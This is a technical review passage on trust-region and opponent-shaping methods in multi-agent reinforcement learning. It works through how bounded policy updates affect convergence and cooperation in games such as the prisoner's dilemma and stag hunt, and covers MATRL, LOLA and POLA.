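One measure of an agent's non-stationarity is the largest KL divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies. If this divergence stays below $\delta$, the changes in the agent's transition probabilities and rewards stay below a multiple of $\sqrt\delta$. This also bounds the agent's dynamic regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best available as the other agents change. The regret bound grows with $\delta^{1/4}$, so halving it requires a $\delta$ one sixteenth as large. It also grows in proportion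 to the number of time steps, so a fixed $\delta$ does not guarantee that the average shortfall per step disappears.

When agents choose independently, the KL divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, so a team can divide the joint radius among its agents. Li and colleagues attribute the trouble with dividing it equally to an inaccurate estimate of the joint divergence, but the sum is exact under their own assumption of independent policies. The three-agent example suggests instead that the same amount of divergence does more harm in an agent whose actions matter to others.

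MAMT tries to estimate how much each agent matters by comparing a central critic's estimate for one agent with and without another agent's action. It takes a large difference as a sign that the two depend on each other. Each agent also learns to predict the others' actions from past observations. MAMT estimates non-stationarity by adding up the divergences between these predictions and the others' current policies, weighted by how much the agents depend on each other. A neural network learns how this total relates to the agents' individual trust-region radii, and MAMT adjusts the radii to raise the agents' estimated returns while keeping the estimated policy change low.

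Li and colleagues compared MAMT with an otherwise similar algorithm that divided the trust-region radius equally among the agents. The two performed about equally well in Spread and Multi-Walker, which have few agents with steady relationships. MAMT did noticeably better in Rover-Tower and Pursuit, where there were more agents and their dependence on each other varied. Adding PPO's clipping to a multi-agent method helped slightly in Spread, did not noticeably help in Rover-Tower or Pursuit, and worsened performance in Multi-Walker. Even in these tasks, where the agents had no conflict of interest, the benefit of a trust region depended on how the algorithm applied it.

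More recently, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, proposed two ways to divide a total KL budget among the agents in HATRPO without the learned network. HATRPO-G repeatedly picks the agent with the largest expected gain per unit of KL divergence and subtracts the divergence its update uses from the budget. HATRPO-W divides the budget by solving a constrained optimisation problem. They report that each method improved final performance by more than 22.5 per cent across their benchmarks, all of which had a common reward.

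An equal division can keep agents from reaching a higher reward. In one example, two agents start near a small peak in the common reward, with a higher peak further away. With equal radii they stay near the small peak, but a larger radius for one agent lets the pair reach the higher one. The best division is therefore not always the most cautious one for each agent.

Ranking updates this way assumes that all the agents accept the same measure of gain. When they share a reward, an agent can give up part of its trust-region radius because a teammate's improvement raises its own reward too. Agents with separate rewards would first have to agree whose improvement should count.

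### Choosing between old and new policies

Wen and colleagues' method, MATRL, does not assume that the agents share a goal. Each agent first uses an ordinary trust-region step to compute a proposed policy that improves its own return against the others' current policies. MATRL then treats the choice of whether to adopt these proposals as a separate game.

For two agents, the improvement in agent $i$'s return satisfies

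$$J_i(\text{new pair}) - J_i(\text{old pair}) \;\ge\; g_i - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\alpha_1\alpha_2\right)^2.$$

The quantity $g_i$ is agent $i$'s expected advantage when both agents use their proposed policies in the situations that the old policies visited. The bracketed term is an upper limit on the probability that at least one agent acts differently under the new policies than under the old ones, if both sets of policies use the same random draws. When both agents change their policies by the same small amount, the bracketed term is about $2\alpha$ and the penalty is about four times that of a single learner.

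This penalty is quadratic, so it becomes negligible for small steps. The bound also holds for any agent rewards. But $g_i$ is not guaranteed to be positive, because agent $i$ chose its proposal to do well against the other agent's old policy, and the other agent may be moving in a direction that harms agent $i$.

MATRL therefore estimates $g_i$ for every combination of old and proposed policies, using data the agents have already collected. With two agents, this produces a two-by-two payoff table. MATRL finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and mixes each agent's old and proposed policies in the equilibrium proportions. Each agent then takes a step that improves its return against the others' mixed policies.

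If the agents in the worked game both propose a full switch to action 1, the small game has the same payoffs as the original and three equilibria. In two of them, one agent switches and the other stays, which earns 2. In the third, each switches with probability 0.4, which earns 0.8. MATRL picks one at random when there are several. It avoids the reward of −1 because both agents switching is not an equilibrium.

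Wen and colleagues tested MATRL on three thousand random two-by-two games. In cyclic games, where the players' best replies form a cycle, it converged 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for plain gradient ascent and 80.9 per cent for a version that looks one step ahead. In a grid world where two agents collect apples and lemons that are worth different amounts to each agent, MATRL reached a total reward of 18 while independent PPO stayed at −2. Training took about 1.1 to 1.2 times as long with two to four agents. The payoff table grows quickly, however, because $n$ agents have $2^n$ combinations of old and proposed policies. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and a StarCraft team of 27 would have about 134 million.

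Convergence to an equilibrium need not make the agents better off. Suppose both players in the single-round prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, and each can either keep that policy or switch to cooperating 40 per cent of the time. Switching is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of this small game is for both to switch, and each player's payoff falls from 2.25 to 2.04.

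## Whether bounded updates lead self-interested learners to cooperate

Even if trust regions make learning converge, the agents may not cooperate. The argument that trust regions encourage cooperation makes four claims: small updates make each agent predictable, predictable agents can adapt to one another, gradual adaptation makes learning converge, and it converges to cooperation. The first three each hold under some conditions, but they do not imply the fourth. For example, two agents that each become one percentage point more likely to defect with every update are predictable and well adapted to each other, but they are converging to an equilibrium of mutual defection.

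### What predictability is worth

With an update radius of 0.01 in total variation, data about a partner stays reliable for several updates, but not indefinitely. A hundred updates of that size in the same direction can turn a partner that always cooperates into one that always defects.

In a repeated game, a small change in policy can also cause a large change in behaviour. Two strict tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. If both policies shift by 0.01 in every situation, each player copies the other's last move only 99 per cent of the time, and a mistaken defection leads to more defections. In the long run, each player cooperates in only half the rounds, and any other small error rate gives the same result. With a discount factor of 0.96, which puts more weight on the early rounds, the weighted share of cooperation is about 83 per cent.

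Whether adapting to a partner leads to cooperation depends on how the partner responds. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the condition for a game in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player a larger benefit $b$. Let the partner cooperate with probability $p$ after the learner cooperates and with probability $q$ after the learner defects. The difference $r = p - q$ is the partner's degree of reciprocity. If the learner cooperates in a share $x$ of all rounds, the partner cooperates in a share $q + rx$, and the learner's average payoff is

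$$b(q + rx) - cx = bq + (br - c)\,x.$$

A learner therefore gains from cooperating more often only if $r$ exceeds $c/b$. The payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used correspond to $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, apart from a constant, so the threshold is one half. Discounting raises it slightly, to about 0.52 at a discount factor of 0.96, because the partner responds one round later.

A trust region keeps a partner's policy from changing quickly, but it doesn't make an unconditional policy reciprocal. A partner that always cooperates is fully predictable but has a degree of reciprocity of zero, so a learner that adapts to it will defect. Tit-for-tat is just as predictable, but its degree of reciprocity is 1, so a learner that adapts to it will cooperate.

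### Why smaller steps do not remove the externality

The effect of two simultaneous updates on one agent's return splits into two parts. Foerster and colleagues approximate an agent's return after the other agent's update by a first-order expansion, and Baumann and colleagues expand the sum of all the agents' returns when every agent updates. Applied to agent 1's own return $J_1$, with both agents updating, the same expansion gives

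$$J_1(\theta_1+\Delta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta_2) - J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) \;\approx\; \Delta_1\cdot\nabla_1 J_1 \;+\; \Delta_2\cdot\nabla_2 J_1.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is agent $i$'s update and $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to agent $i$'s parameters. The term $\Delta_1\cdot\nabla_1 J_1$ is the effect of agent 1's own update on its return, and $\Delta_2\cdot\nabla_2 J_1$ is the externality, the effect of agent 2's update on that return.

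If both agents are naive learners with step size $\eta$, each update is $\Delta_i = \eta\nabla_i J_i$. The own effect becomes $\eta\,\|\nabla_1 J_1\|^2$, which is never negative. The externality becomes $\eta\,\nabla_2 J_2\cdot\nabla_2 J_1$, which is positive if the direction that helps agent 2 also helps agent 1 and negative if it hurts agent 1. In a common-reward game the two gradients are identical, so the externality can't be negative either, which is why small enough steps are safe for a team. When the gradients conflict, halving $\eta$ halves both the gain and the harm, so their ratio stays the same. The trust-region penalties that shrink with the square of the step cover the error of the first-order approximation, but not the externality, which is a term in the approximation itself.

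In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with probability $x$ against a partner that cooperates with probability $y$ expects

$$J_1 = 1 - x + 4y - xy.$$

Lowering $x$ by a small amount $d$ raises this payoff by $(1+y)d$. If the partner lowers $y$ by $d$, the payoff falls by $(4-x)d$. If both do so, the payoff falls by a further $d^2$. The table shows the results for each agent when both start at 0.9. The update radius limits total variation. A learner that maximises its surrogate in this game always uses the whole radius, because the surrogate is linear.

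| Step $d$ | Own effect | Externality | Actual change | Updates until both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.13 | 9 |
| 0.01 | +0.019 | −0.031 | −0.0121 | 90 |
| 0.001 | +0.0019 | −0.0031 | −0.001201 | 900 |

With a step of 0.01, each agent correctly calculates that its own update will raise its payoff by 0.019 if its partner keeps the old policy, but after both update, each is 0.0121 worse off. The smaller radius reduces the loss per update but requires more updates to reach the same outcome. This happens from every starting point. When both agents cooperate with the same probability $x$, a joint step of size $d$ lowers each agent's payoff by about $(3-2x)d$, which is at least $d$.

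The delay can still have some value. If training ends after 100 updates, agents with a step of 0.001 still cooperate 80 per cent of the time, while agents with a step of 0.01 stopped cooperating after 90 updates. But the delay can also mislead an experimenter, who might mistake an unfinished decline for stable cooperation.

An agent can't protect itself by reducing only its own radius. If agent 1 uses a step of 0.01 and agent 2 a step of 0.001, agent 1 gains about 0.016 from the first joint update and agent 2 loses about 0.029. Agent 2 loses because agent 1 reduces its cooperation ten times as fast.

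### When small steps help learning settle

Gradual learning does not always settle down. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. If both follow their exact gradients, each update multiplies their distance from this equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+16\eta^2}$, until a policy reaches the edge of its range. A step size of 0.05 increases the distance by 2 per cent per update and a step size of 0.005 by 0.02 per cent, so a smaller step only slows the players' movement away from equilibrium. In the repeated version of this game, Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners with exact gradients never ended at the equilibrium in 50 training runs.

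Matching pennies is a purely competitive game. In the stag hunt, smaller steps can make the players settle instead of cycling. As before, hunting stag is the better choice only when the partner does so more than half the time. Each pair in the table gives the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. Each player changes its probability by a fixed step in the direction that benefits it, or leaves it unchanged if its partner's probability is exactly one half.

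| Start | Step | Next policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.4, 0.7), (0.7, 0.4), (0.4, 0.7) | Endless cycle |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.05 | (0.65, 0.45), (0.60, 0.50), (0.60, 0.55), (0.65, 0.60) | Both hunt stag |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.05 | (0.55, 0.35), (0.50, 0.40), (0.45, 0.40), (0.40, 0.35) | Both hunt hare |

With steps of 0.3, the two players keep swapping places, each reacting to a policy the other has just abandoned. When the steps are 0.05, one player crosses the halfway mark first, and from then on both move in the same direction.

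The starting probabilities determine which player crosses one half first. While one player is above one half and the other below, their steps are equal and opposite, so the sum of their probabilities stays the same. Small steps lead both players to hunt stag if that sum is greater than 1 and hare if it is less than 1. Each outcome's basin of attraction is therefore half of all possible starting pairs. Cutting the step from 0.05 to 0.005 would not move either start in the table into the other basin.

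Players can even earn less by settling than by cycling. From (0.6, 0.3), steps of 0.3 also produce an endless cycle, in which each player earns 1.36 on average. With the smaller steps, players who start from the same point both end up hunting hare, and each earns 1.

Unequal steps move the boundary between the basins. The start at (0.6, 0.3) leads to hare hunting when both steps are 0.05. If the first player's step is only 0.01, it is still at 0.56 when the second player reaches 0.50, and both then move towards stag. From (0.7, 0.4), equal steps of 0.05 lead to stag hunting. If the second player's step is reduced to 0.01, the first player falls to 0.50 while the second has climbed only to 0.44, and both end up hunting hare. A smaller step favours cooperation here when the more cooperative player takes it.

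### Reaching cooperation and keeping it

An experiment by Baumann and colleagues separates reaching cooperation from keeping it. Pairs of learners, each starting with a cooperation probability of 0.25, played 4,000 episodes of a single-round game. A separate planning agent could give them extra rewards or penalties to encourage cooperation. The experimenters then switched the planning agent off, and the learners played another 4,000 episodes. The stag hunt had the payoffs used above, and the prisoner's dilemma had a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

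| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| No planning agent | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| With the planning agent | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 99.6% |

Without the planning agent, the learners defected in both games. In the stag hunt, this agrees with the boundary calculated above, because two probabilities of 0.25 add up to only 0.5. Once the planning agent had brought both stag hunt players close to certain cooperation, their own gradients kept them there. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of learner with the same step size of 0.01 went back to defecting. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, so a small step helps to maintain cooperation only where the incentives already support it.

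When bounded updates do lead learners to cooperate, a small radius protects that cooperation from unlucky samples. Suppose both players in the stag hunt choose stag with probability 0.7, and each judges its partner from ten games. There is a 4.7 per cent chance that a partner hunts stag in four or fewer of those games and so appears to prefer hare. Both players get such a sample at the same time about once in 450 updates. With steps of 0.3, this moves both to 0.4, inside the basin of hare hunting. With steps of 0.05, they are still at 0.65, and the next batch will probably raise their probabilities again. But two players at 0.3 would need a similar coincidence to escape from hare hunting, and small steps make that escape unlikely too. A later section covers cases where noise helps learners leave a bad equilibrium.

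### A guarantee near an equilibrium

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about this kind of protection in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*. It covers any number of players with any combination of interests, as long as the game has finitely many situations and actions. The game must have some chance of ending after every round, which is equivalent to discounting, with a 4 per cent chance of stopping corresponding to a discount factor of 0.96. Every situation must also have some chance of occurring, whatever policies the players use. The players keep their policies fixed during an episode, and between episodes each takes a step along its estimated gradient. If the step produces invalid probabilities, the player uses the nearest valid ones.

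The strongest results concern strict equilibria. In these, every player's policy is deterministic and any change to it lowers that player's return to first order. Write $\pi$ for the players' current policies taken together, $\pi^*$ for the equilibrium, and $v(\pi)$ for the list of the players' gradients, each with respect to its own policy. Close to a strict equilibrium, there is a positive number $\mu$ for which

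$$\langle v(\pi),\ \pi - \pi^*\rangle \;\le\; -\mu\,\|\pi - \pi^*\|.$$

The left side is negative when the gradients point back towards the equilibrium. The right side means that this pull doesn't fade as the players get closer to it. For the equilibrium where both players hunt stag, the left side is $(2y-1)(x-1) + (2x-1)(y-1)$, which is negative whenever both probabilities are above one half and at least one is below 1.

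The step size has to shrink over time. At update $n$ it is $\eta/(n+m)^p$, where $\eta$ and $m$ are constants and $1/2 < p \le 1$. These steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out, but their sum is still infinite, so the players can always cover the remaining distance. The gradient estimates may be noisy and biased. If the typical size of the noise grows like $n^{\ell_\sigma}$, then $p - \ell_\sigma$ must exceed $1/2$. If the bias shrinks like $n^{-\ell_b}$, then $p + \ell_b$ must exceed 1.

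Under these conditions, every strict equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which the players converge to it with high probability. A small enough $\eta$ or a large enough $m$ brings that probability arbitrarily close to 1. The speed of convergence depends on what information the players have. The rates below hold when $p = 1$ and $\eta$ is not too small. These rates also apply to some weaker equilibria, where the pull towards the equilibrium weakens in proportion to the remaining distance.

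| Information | Squared distance from the equilibrium after $n$ updates |
|---|---|
| Exact gradients | $O(1/n)$, or exponentially fast with a suitable constant step |
| Unbiased estimates with bounded variance | $O(1/n)$ |
| Only the rewards from each episode | $O(1/\sqrt n)$ |

Players that know only their rewards use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient estimator that uses the episode's total reward in place of the advantage. Its variance can grow without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, as it does near a deterministic equilibrium. The players therefore mix in random exploration and reduce it over time. This adds a small bias but keeps the variance bounded at each update.

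For strict equilibria, Giannou and colleagues also analysed a variant that adds up all the gradient steps before converting the total into valid probabilities. The total eventually lies so far outside the valid range that a single noisy estimate can't bring it back. With high probability, the players then reach the equilibrium exactly after a finite number of updates.

This is good evidence that small updates can preserve cooperation, although the method differs from PPO in several ways. The theorem covers policies represented as tables of probabilities and updated in shrinking steps, while PPO normally trains a neural network with a fixed clipping range. Giannou and colleagues left parametrised policies to future work. The theorem also gives no general formula for the size of the neighbourhood.

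Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why the guarantee has to be local. First, a game can have several equilibria, and gradient learning can also end in a cycle, so the result must depend on where the players start. Second, however close to an equilibrium they start, an unlucky series of estimates can move them out of the basin, possibly permanently. A smaller step makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

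### Which cooperative strategies are strict equilibria

Mutual stag hunting is a strict equilibrium, so the theorem applies to it. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on which strategy maintains cooperation. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic strategies that respond only to the previous round. Two players took turns learning the best reply to each other, and a strategy counted as an equilibrium if it was the only best reply to itself after every possible outcome of the previous round.

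Only three strategies passed for more than isolated values of the discount factor: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so a single defection normally ends cooperation for good. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects. The table shows the conditions applied to three sets of payoffs, each in the order $T$, $R$, $P$, $S$. The second set is from Foerster and colleagues, and the third is the prisoner's dilemma that Baumann and colleagues used.

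| Strategy | Condition | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Always | Always | Always |
| Grim trigger | $\gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P}$ | $\gamma > 1/2$ | $\gamma > 1/2$ | $\gamma > 1/3$ |
| Win-stay lose-shift | $T+P<2R$ and $\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$ | Never | Never | $\gamma > 1/2$ |
| Tit-for-tat | $T+S=R+P$ and $\gamma = \frac{T-R}{R-S}$ | Never | Only $\gamma = 1/2$ | Only $\gamma = 1/3$ |

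Tit-for-tat fails because it retaliates too readily against itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.96, two tit-for-tat players that have just defected on each other will defect forever and earn 25 each. If one of them cooperated from then on, it would get 0 once and 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 72. Lowering the discount factor doesn't solve the problem. At two thirds, the lowest value at which continued cooperation is worthwhile, a player would still earn 6 by cooperating after mutual defection, instead of 3 by defecting. At the isolated values in the table, cooperating and defecting earn exactly the same against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat isn't strict even there.

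Two tit-for-tat players that start by cooperating are still in a Nash equilibrium at 0.96, because they never reach the situations in which their policy is a mistake. Once errors or random starting conditions produce those situations, a player's gradient points towards forgiving a defection, and the pair begins to move away from strict tit-for-tat.

Grim trigger has no such weakness. At the same payoffs and discount factor, after mutual cooperation, continuing to cooperate earns 75 and defecting earns 29, as against tit-for-tat. After any other outcome, the partner will defect forever, so defecting is worth 25 and cooperating once before defecting is worth 24. Grim trigger is therefore strict, because every situation has a single best action, and the theorem applies to it if every situation occurs often enough for the players to learn from it.

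The theorem guarantees that the policy stays stable, but the players can still stop cooperating. If each of two grim players makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. It can then resume only when both players err at once, so in the long run both cooperate in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. A small update radius could therefore keep both policies stable while the players defect almost all the time.

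Grim trigger is also an example of why every situation has to occur during training. Usui and Ueda trained a learner against a fixed grim player at a discount factor of 0.2, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile with their payoffs. The learner still learned grim trigger instead of always defecting. Its first defection ended cooperation permanently, so it had only one sample of the value of defecting against a cooperator. When the grim player made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, cooperation occasionally resumed, and the learner learned to always defect.

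Longer memory adds more candidate strategies. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) identifies three equilibrium strategies that use the last two rounds, including variants of grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. They remain equilibria when both players can learn strategies with a longer memory. The search was not exhaustive, because the number of possible strategies grows very quickly with memory.

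Always defecting passes the test for all payoffs and discount factors, so the theorem gives the same kind of local convergence guarantee for mutual defection as for mutual grim trigger. This guarantee does not determine which of the two a pair of learners will approach from an arbitrary start.

### What naive learners do in the iterated game

Two naive learners with random starting policies nearly always end up defecting. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, the average reward was −1.98 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1, so one run of mutual cooperation and 49 of mutual defection would produce this average and standard deviation, although the paper doesn't break the results down this way. Most of the trained agents defected in every situation.

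The agents in those runs had the exact gradient of their return, so sampling noise can't explain their failure to cooperate. Agents that estimated their gradients from batches of 4,000 games had the same average reward, with almost no variation between runs. Variance control can at most provide a perfect estimate of the gradient, which was not enough to produce cooperation here. A smaller step would not have changed the direction of that gradient either.

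The reciprocity threshold helps to explain why. Consider a partner that responds only to the learner's last move and whose two probabilities, $p$ and $q$, are random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than 0.52 is about 11 per cent, and the chance that both members of a pair pass the threshold is a little over 1 per cent. Most random partners therefore give a learner no reason to cooperate. As the learner becomes less cooperative, it usually becomes less responsive as well, which removes the partner's reason to cooperate. These figures don't predict the result that Foerster and colleagues found, because their policies had more parameters and a pair can cross the threshold during learning.

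Meulemans and colleagues, who also trained agents with exact gradients, describe the cooperative equilibria of this game as notoriously hard to reach when each agent maximises its own reward. Foerster and colleagues developed LOLA to address this failure. In LOLA, each agent accounts for how its policy will affect the other's next update.

### An exception in large populations

Naive learners can learn to cooperate if there are many of them and they learn at different speeds. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against every member of the population. Each agent adjusted two probabilities, $p$ of cooperating after a partner cooperated and $q$ of cooperating after a partner defected, neither of which could fall below 0.001. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, so cooperating raised an agent's payoff only against partners with a degree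 of reciprocity above one half. Each agent followed the exact, noise-free gradient of its average payoff and did not anticipate the others' learning.

When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. Its members almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave them nearly the highest payoff the population could achieve.

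Most agents in a random population are not very reciprocal, so in both populations every agent's gradient at first pointed towards less cooperation, and forgiveness fell to its minimum. Fast learners also became much less willing to return cooperation, but some slow learners had started with a high $p$ and changed so little that they kept it. Once forgiveness had collapsed, these slow learners gave other agents a reason to return cooperation, and their numbers grew. In the population with equal learning rates, no agent had kept such a high $p$.

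The learning rates mattered mainly in this early stage, because the distribution of $p$ had largely determined the outcome by the time forgiveness collapsed. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave everyone in the mixed population the same low learning rate at that point, the population still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they gave the other population mixed learning rates at the same point, it still ended in defection.

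The paper proves part of this in a theorem. Once forgiveness is at its minimum, a partner with reciprocity $s$ contributes to everyone else's gradient with a weight proportional to $(bs-c)(1+s)$, which is positive when $s$ is above the threshold $c/b$ and negative below it. If the weights add up to a positive number, every agent becomes more reciprocal at the next update, which makes the sum larger, and the population reaches tit-for-tat. If the sum is negative even when the positive weights are exaggerated, the population reaches universal defection. Neither condition contains a learning rate, and the theorem holds for steps of any size.

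The result for tit-for-tat assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but in the simulations it rises again as cooperation spreads. Neither simulated population met either condition when forgiveness collapsed. The population with equal learning rates met the condition for defection by update 1,900.

Small steps would not protect this kind of cooperation the way they protect a strict equilibrium, because an agent that strays has no incentive to return. In a population of generous tit-for-tat players, the degree of reciprocity is exactly $c/b$, so each agent earns the same whatever it does. If all the agents become slightly more forgiving, a population with equal learning rates provably never returns to generous tit-for-tat. Mixed learning rates, which had produced the cooperation, also restored it when Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed a random part of the population, with a return to full reciprocity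 in all 500 simulations.

A learning rate multiplies the gradient, while an update radius caps the change of policy. Despite this difference, the simulations and the stag hunt with unequal steps suggest a similar conclusion, that slowing every agent equally has little effect on where they end up, but slowing them unequally can change the outcome if the slower learners are the more cooperative ones.

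The evidence for this is weaker in small groups. In populations of ten, only a small to moderate share of simulations reached cooperation over much of the range of payoffs and learning rates that Wolfe and Plotkin tried. Populations of 1,000 almost always or almost never reached cooperation, depending on the payoffs and on how much the learning rates varied. Small random changes to the updates also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but a single pair of learners with the same kind of random changes still ended in mutual defection.

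## Trust regions combined with anticipation of the other agent's learning

Naive learners compute each update as if the other agent's policy were fixed. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its update by considering how that update will change what the other agent learns next. Some shaping methods also limit how far a policy may move, so their results help separate the effect of a trust region from the effect of anticipating the other agent's learning.

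### LOLA and LookAhead

In LOLA, agent 1 maximises $J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta_2)$, its return after agent 2 has taken one naive gradient step $\Delta_2 = \eta\nabla_2 J_2$. That step depends on agent 1's policy, because agent 2 learns from the games they play together. Foerster and colleagues therefore differentiate through it, which gives the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 J_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 J_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 J_2,$$

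where $\delta$ is agent 1's step size. The last term measures how agent 1's policy alters agent 2's next update and what that alteration is worth to agent 1. In other words, LOLA includes its own influence on the externality.

LookAhead, an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, also predicts the other agent's step, but it treats the prediction as given and learns a best response to it. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Agent 2 cooperates in a share $x$ of all rounds, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ after agent 2 cooperates and $q$ after it defects. The average payoffs are

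$$J_1 = 2x - \big(q + (p-q)x\big), \qquad J_2 = 2\big(q + (p-q)x\big) - x.$$

Let $x$, $p$ and $q$ all start at 0.5. Agent 2's gradient is $2(p-q) - 1 = -1$, so with $\eta = 0.2$ its next step lowers $x$ to 0.3. The table shows the gradient agent 1 follows under each method.

| Method | Gradient for $p$ | Gradient for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LookAhead | −0.3 | −0.7 |
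| LOLA | +0.3 | −1.3 |

The naive learner becomes less cooperative after both moves. So does LookAhead, which differs only in using 0.3 instead of 0.5 to calculate how much payoff it will lose by cooperating. LOLA moves towards tit-for-tat because it also takes into account that a higher $p$ would make agent 2's next step less harmful. Raising $p$ by a small amount raises agent 2's step by 0.4 times that amount, and each unit of $x$ adds 2 to agent 1's payoff. This adds 0.8 to the gradient for $p$ and subtracts 0.8 from the gradient for $q$.

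The added term is proportional to $\eta$. In this example, $p$ rises only if $\eta$ exceeds 0.125. Below that, LOLA makes the agent less cooperative after both moves, as naive learning does. An agent that expects its partner to change very little has little reason to try to influence that change, so a small update radius for the partner weakens the agent's incentive to reciprocate.

To produce cooperation, LOLA also needs a game in which agents' policies can depend on earlier moves. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the term LOLA adds is $-(4-x)\eta$, where $x$ is now agent 1's own probability of cooperating. This term pushes agent 1 further towards defection, because agent 2 gains more from defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

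In the iterated game, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned −1.06 per round on average, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result, measuring −1.04.

### Why the choice of parameters changes the outcome

Two sets of parameters can describe the same policy and still lead LOLA to different updates, because a gradient step depends on how the parameters map to action probabilities. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a change of basis. Usually, each of the five situations in the iterated prisoner's dilemma has its own parameter, which sets the log-odds of cooperating there. The changed version can still represent every policy, but one parameter affects all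 five situations. Raising it by 1 raises the log-odds by 1 in the situation where the agent has just cooperated and the other has defected, and lowers them by 2 in the other four.

Suppose a gradient step would lower the log-odds of cooperating by 1 in every situation under the usual parameters. Under the changed ones, the shared parameter gets a gradient of $4 \times 2 - 1 = 7$, because raising it increases defection in four of the five situations. The step now changes the log-odds by −15 in those four and by +7 in the fifth, so it favours cooperation with a partner that has just defected. LOLA agents with the changed parameters ended up with much the same pattern, cooperating about 96 per cent of the time after being exploited and almost never otherwise.

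The same problem occurs in neural networks, though less obviously. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks different weights but the same policy, and a single LOLA update produced very different policies. A trust region avoids this dependence on the weights if it is measured by KL divergence, which compares action probabilities rather than parameters.

### The two penalties in POLA

An ordinary gradient step already contains a limit on movement, which becomes visible when one writes it as a maximisation:

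$$\theta + \lambda\nabla J(\theta) = \arg\max_{\theta'}\left[J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\right].$$

The step maximises a straight-line approximation of the return minus a penalty on the distance between old and new parameters. Proximal LOLA, or POLA, uses the return itself in place of the approximation and penalises the change in policy instead. It does this for both agents. For every candidate policy $\pi_1''$, agent 1 first works out how agent 2 would respond:

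$$\pi_2'(\pi_1'') = \arg\max_{\pi_2''}\left[J_2(\pi_1'',\pi_2'') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_2'')\right].$$

It then chooses its own new policy with that response in mind:

$$\pi_1' = \arg\max_{\pi_1''}\left[J_1\big(\pi_1'',\pi_2'(\pi_1'')\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_1'')\right].$$

$D$ is a divergence between policies, such as the KL divergence. The outer penalty, with strength $\beta_{\text{out}}$, acts as an ordinary trust region and keeps agent 1 near its old policy. The inner penalty, with strength $\beta_{\text{in}}$, limits how far agent 1 assumes agent 2 will move, but doesn't limit what agent 2 actually does. If $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is very large, the predicted response disappears and agent 1 becomes a naive learner with a trust region. If $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is zero, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will jump straight to its best response.

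The ideal update is invariant to parameterisation because returns and divergences depend only on action probabilities. Two sets of parameters that describe the same pair of policies therefore define the same two maximisation problems, and if each problem has a single solution, they produce the same new policies. LOLA is the special case in which both agents use linear approximations and penalise parameter distance.

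Solving both problems exactly is usually intractable. Outer POLA replaces agent 2's response with one gradient step of size $\eta$ and optimises agent 1's penalised objective until it converges. POLA-DiCE uses sampled games and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each problem. Neither version is completely invariant to policy parameterisation. Each agent also assumes that its partner ignores how the partner's own update affects others. As with LOLA, this assumption is false when both agents use the method.

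### The POLA experiments

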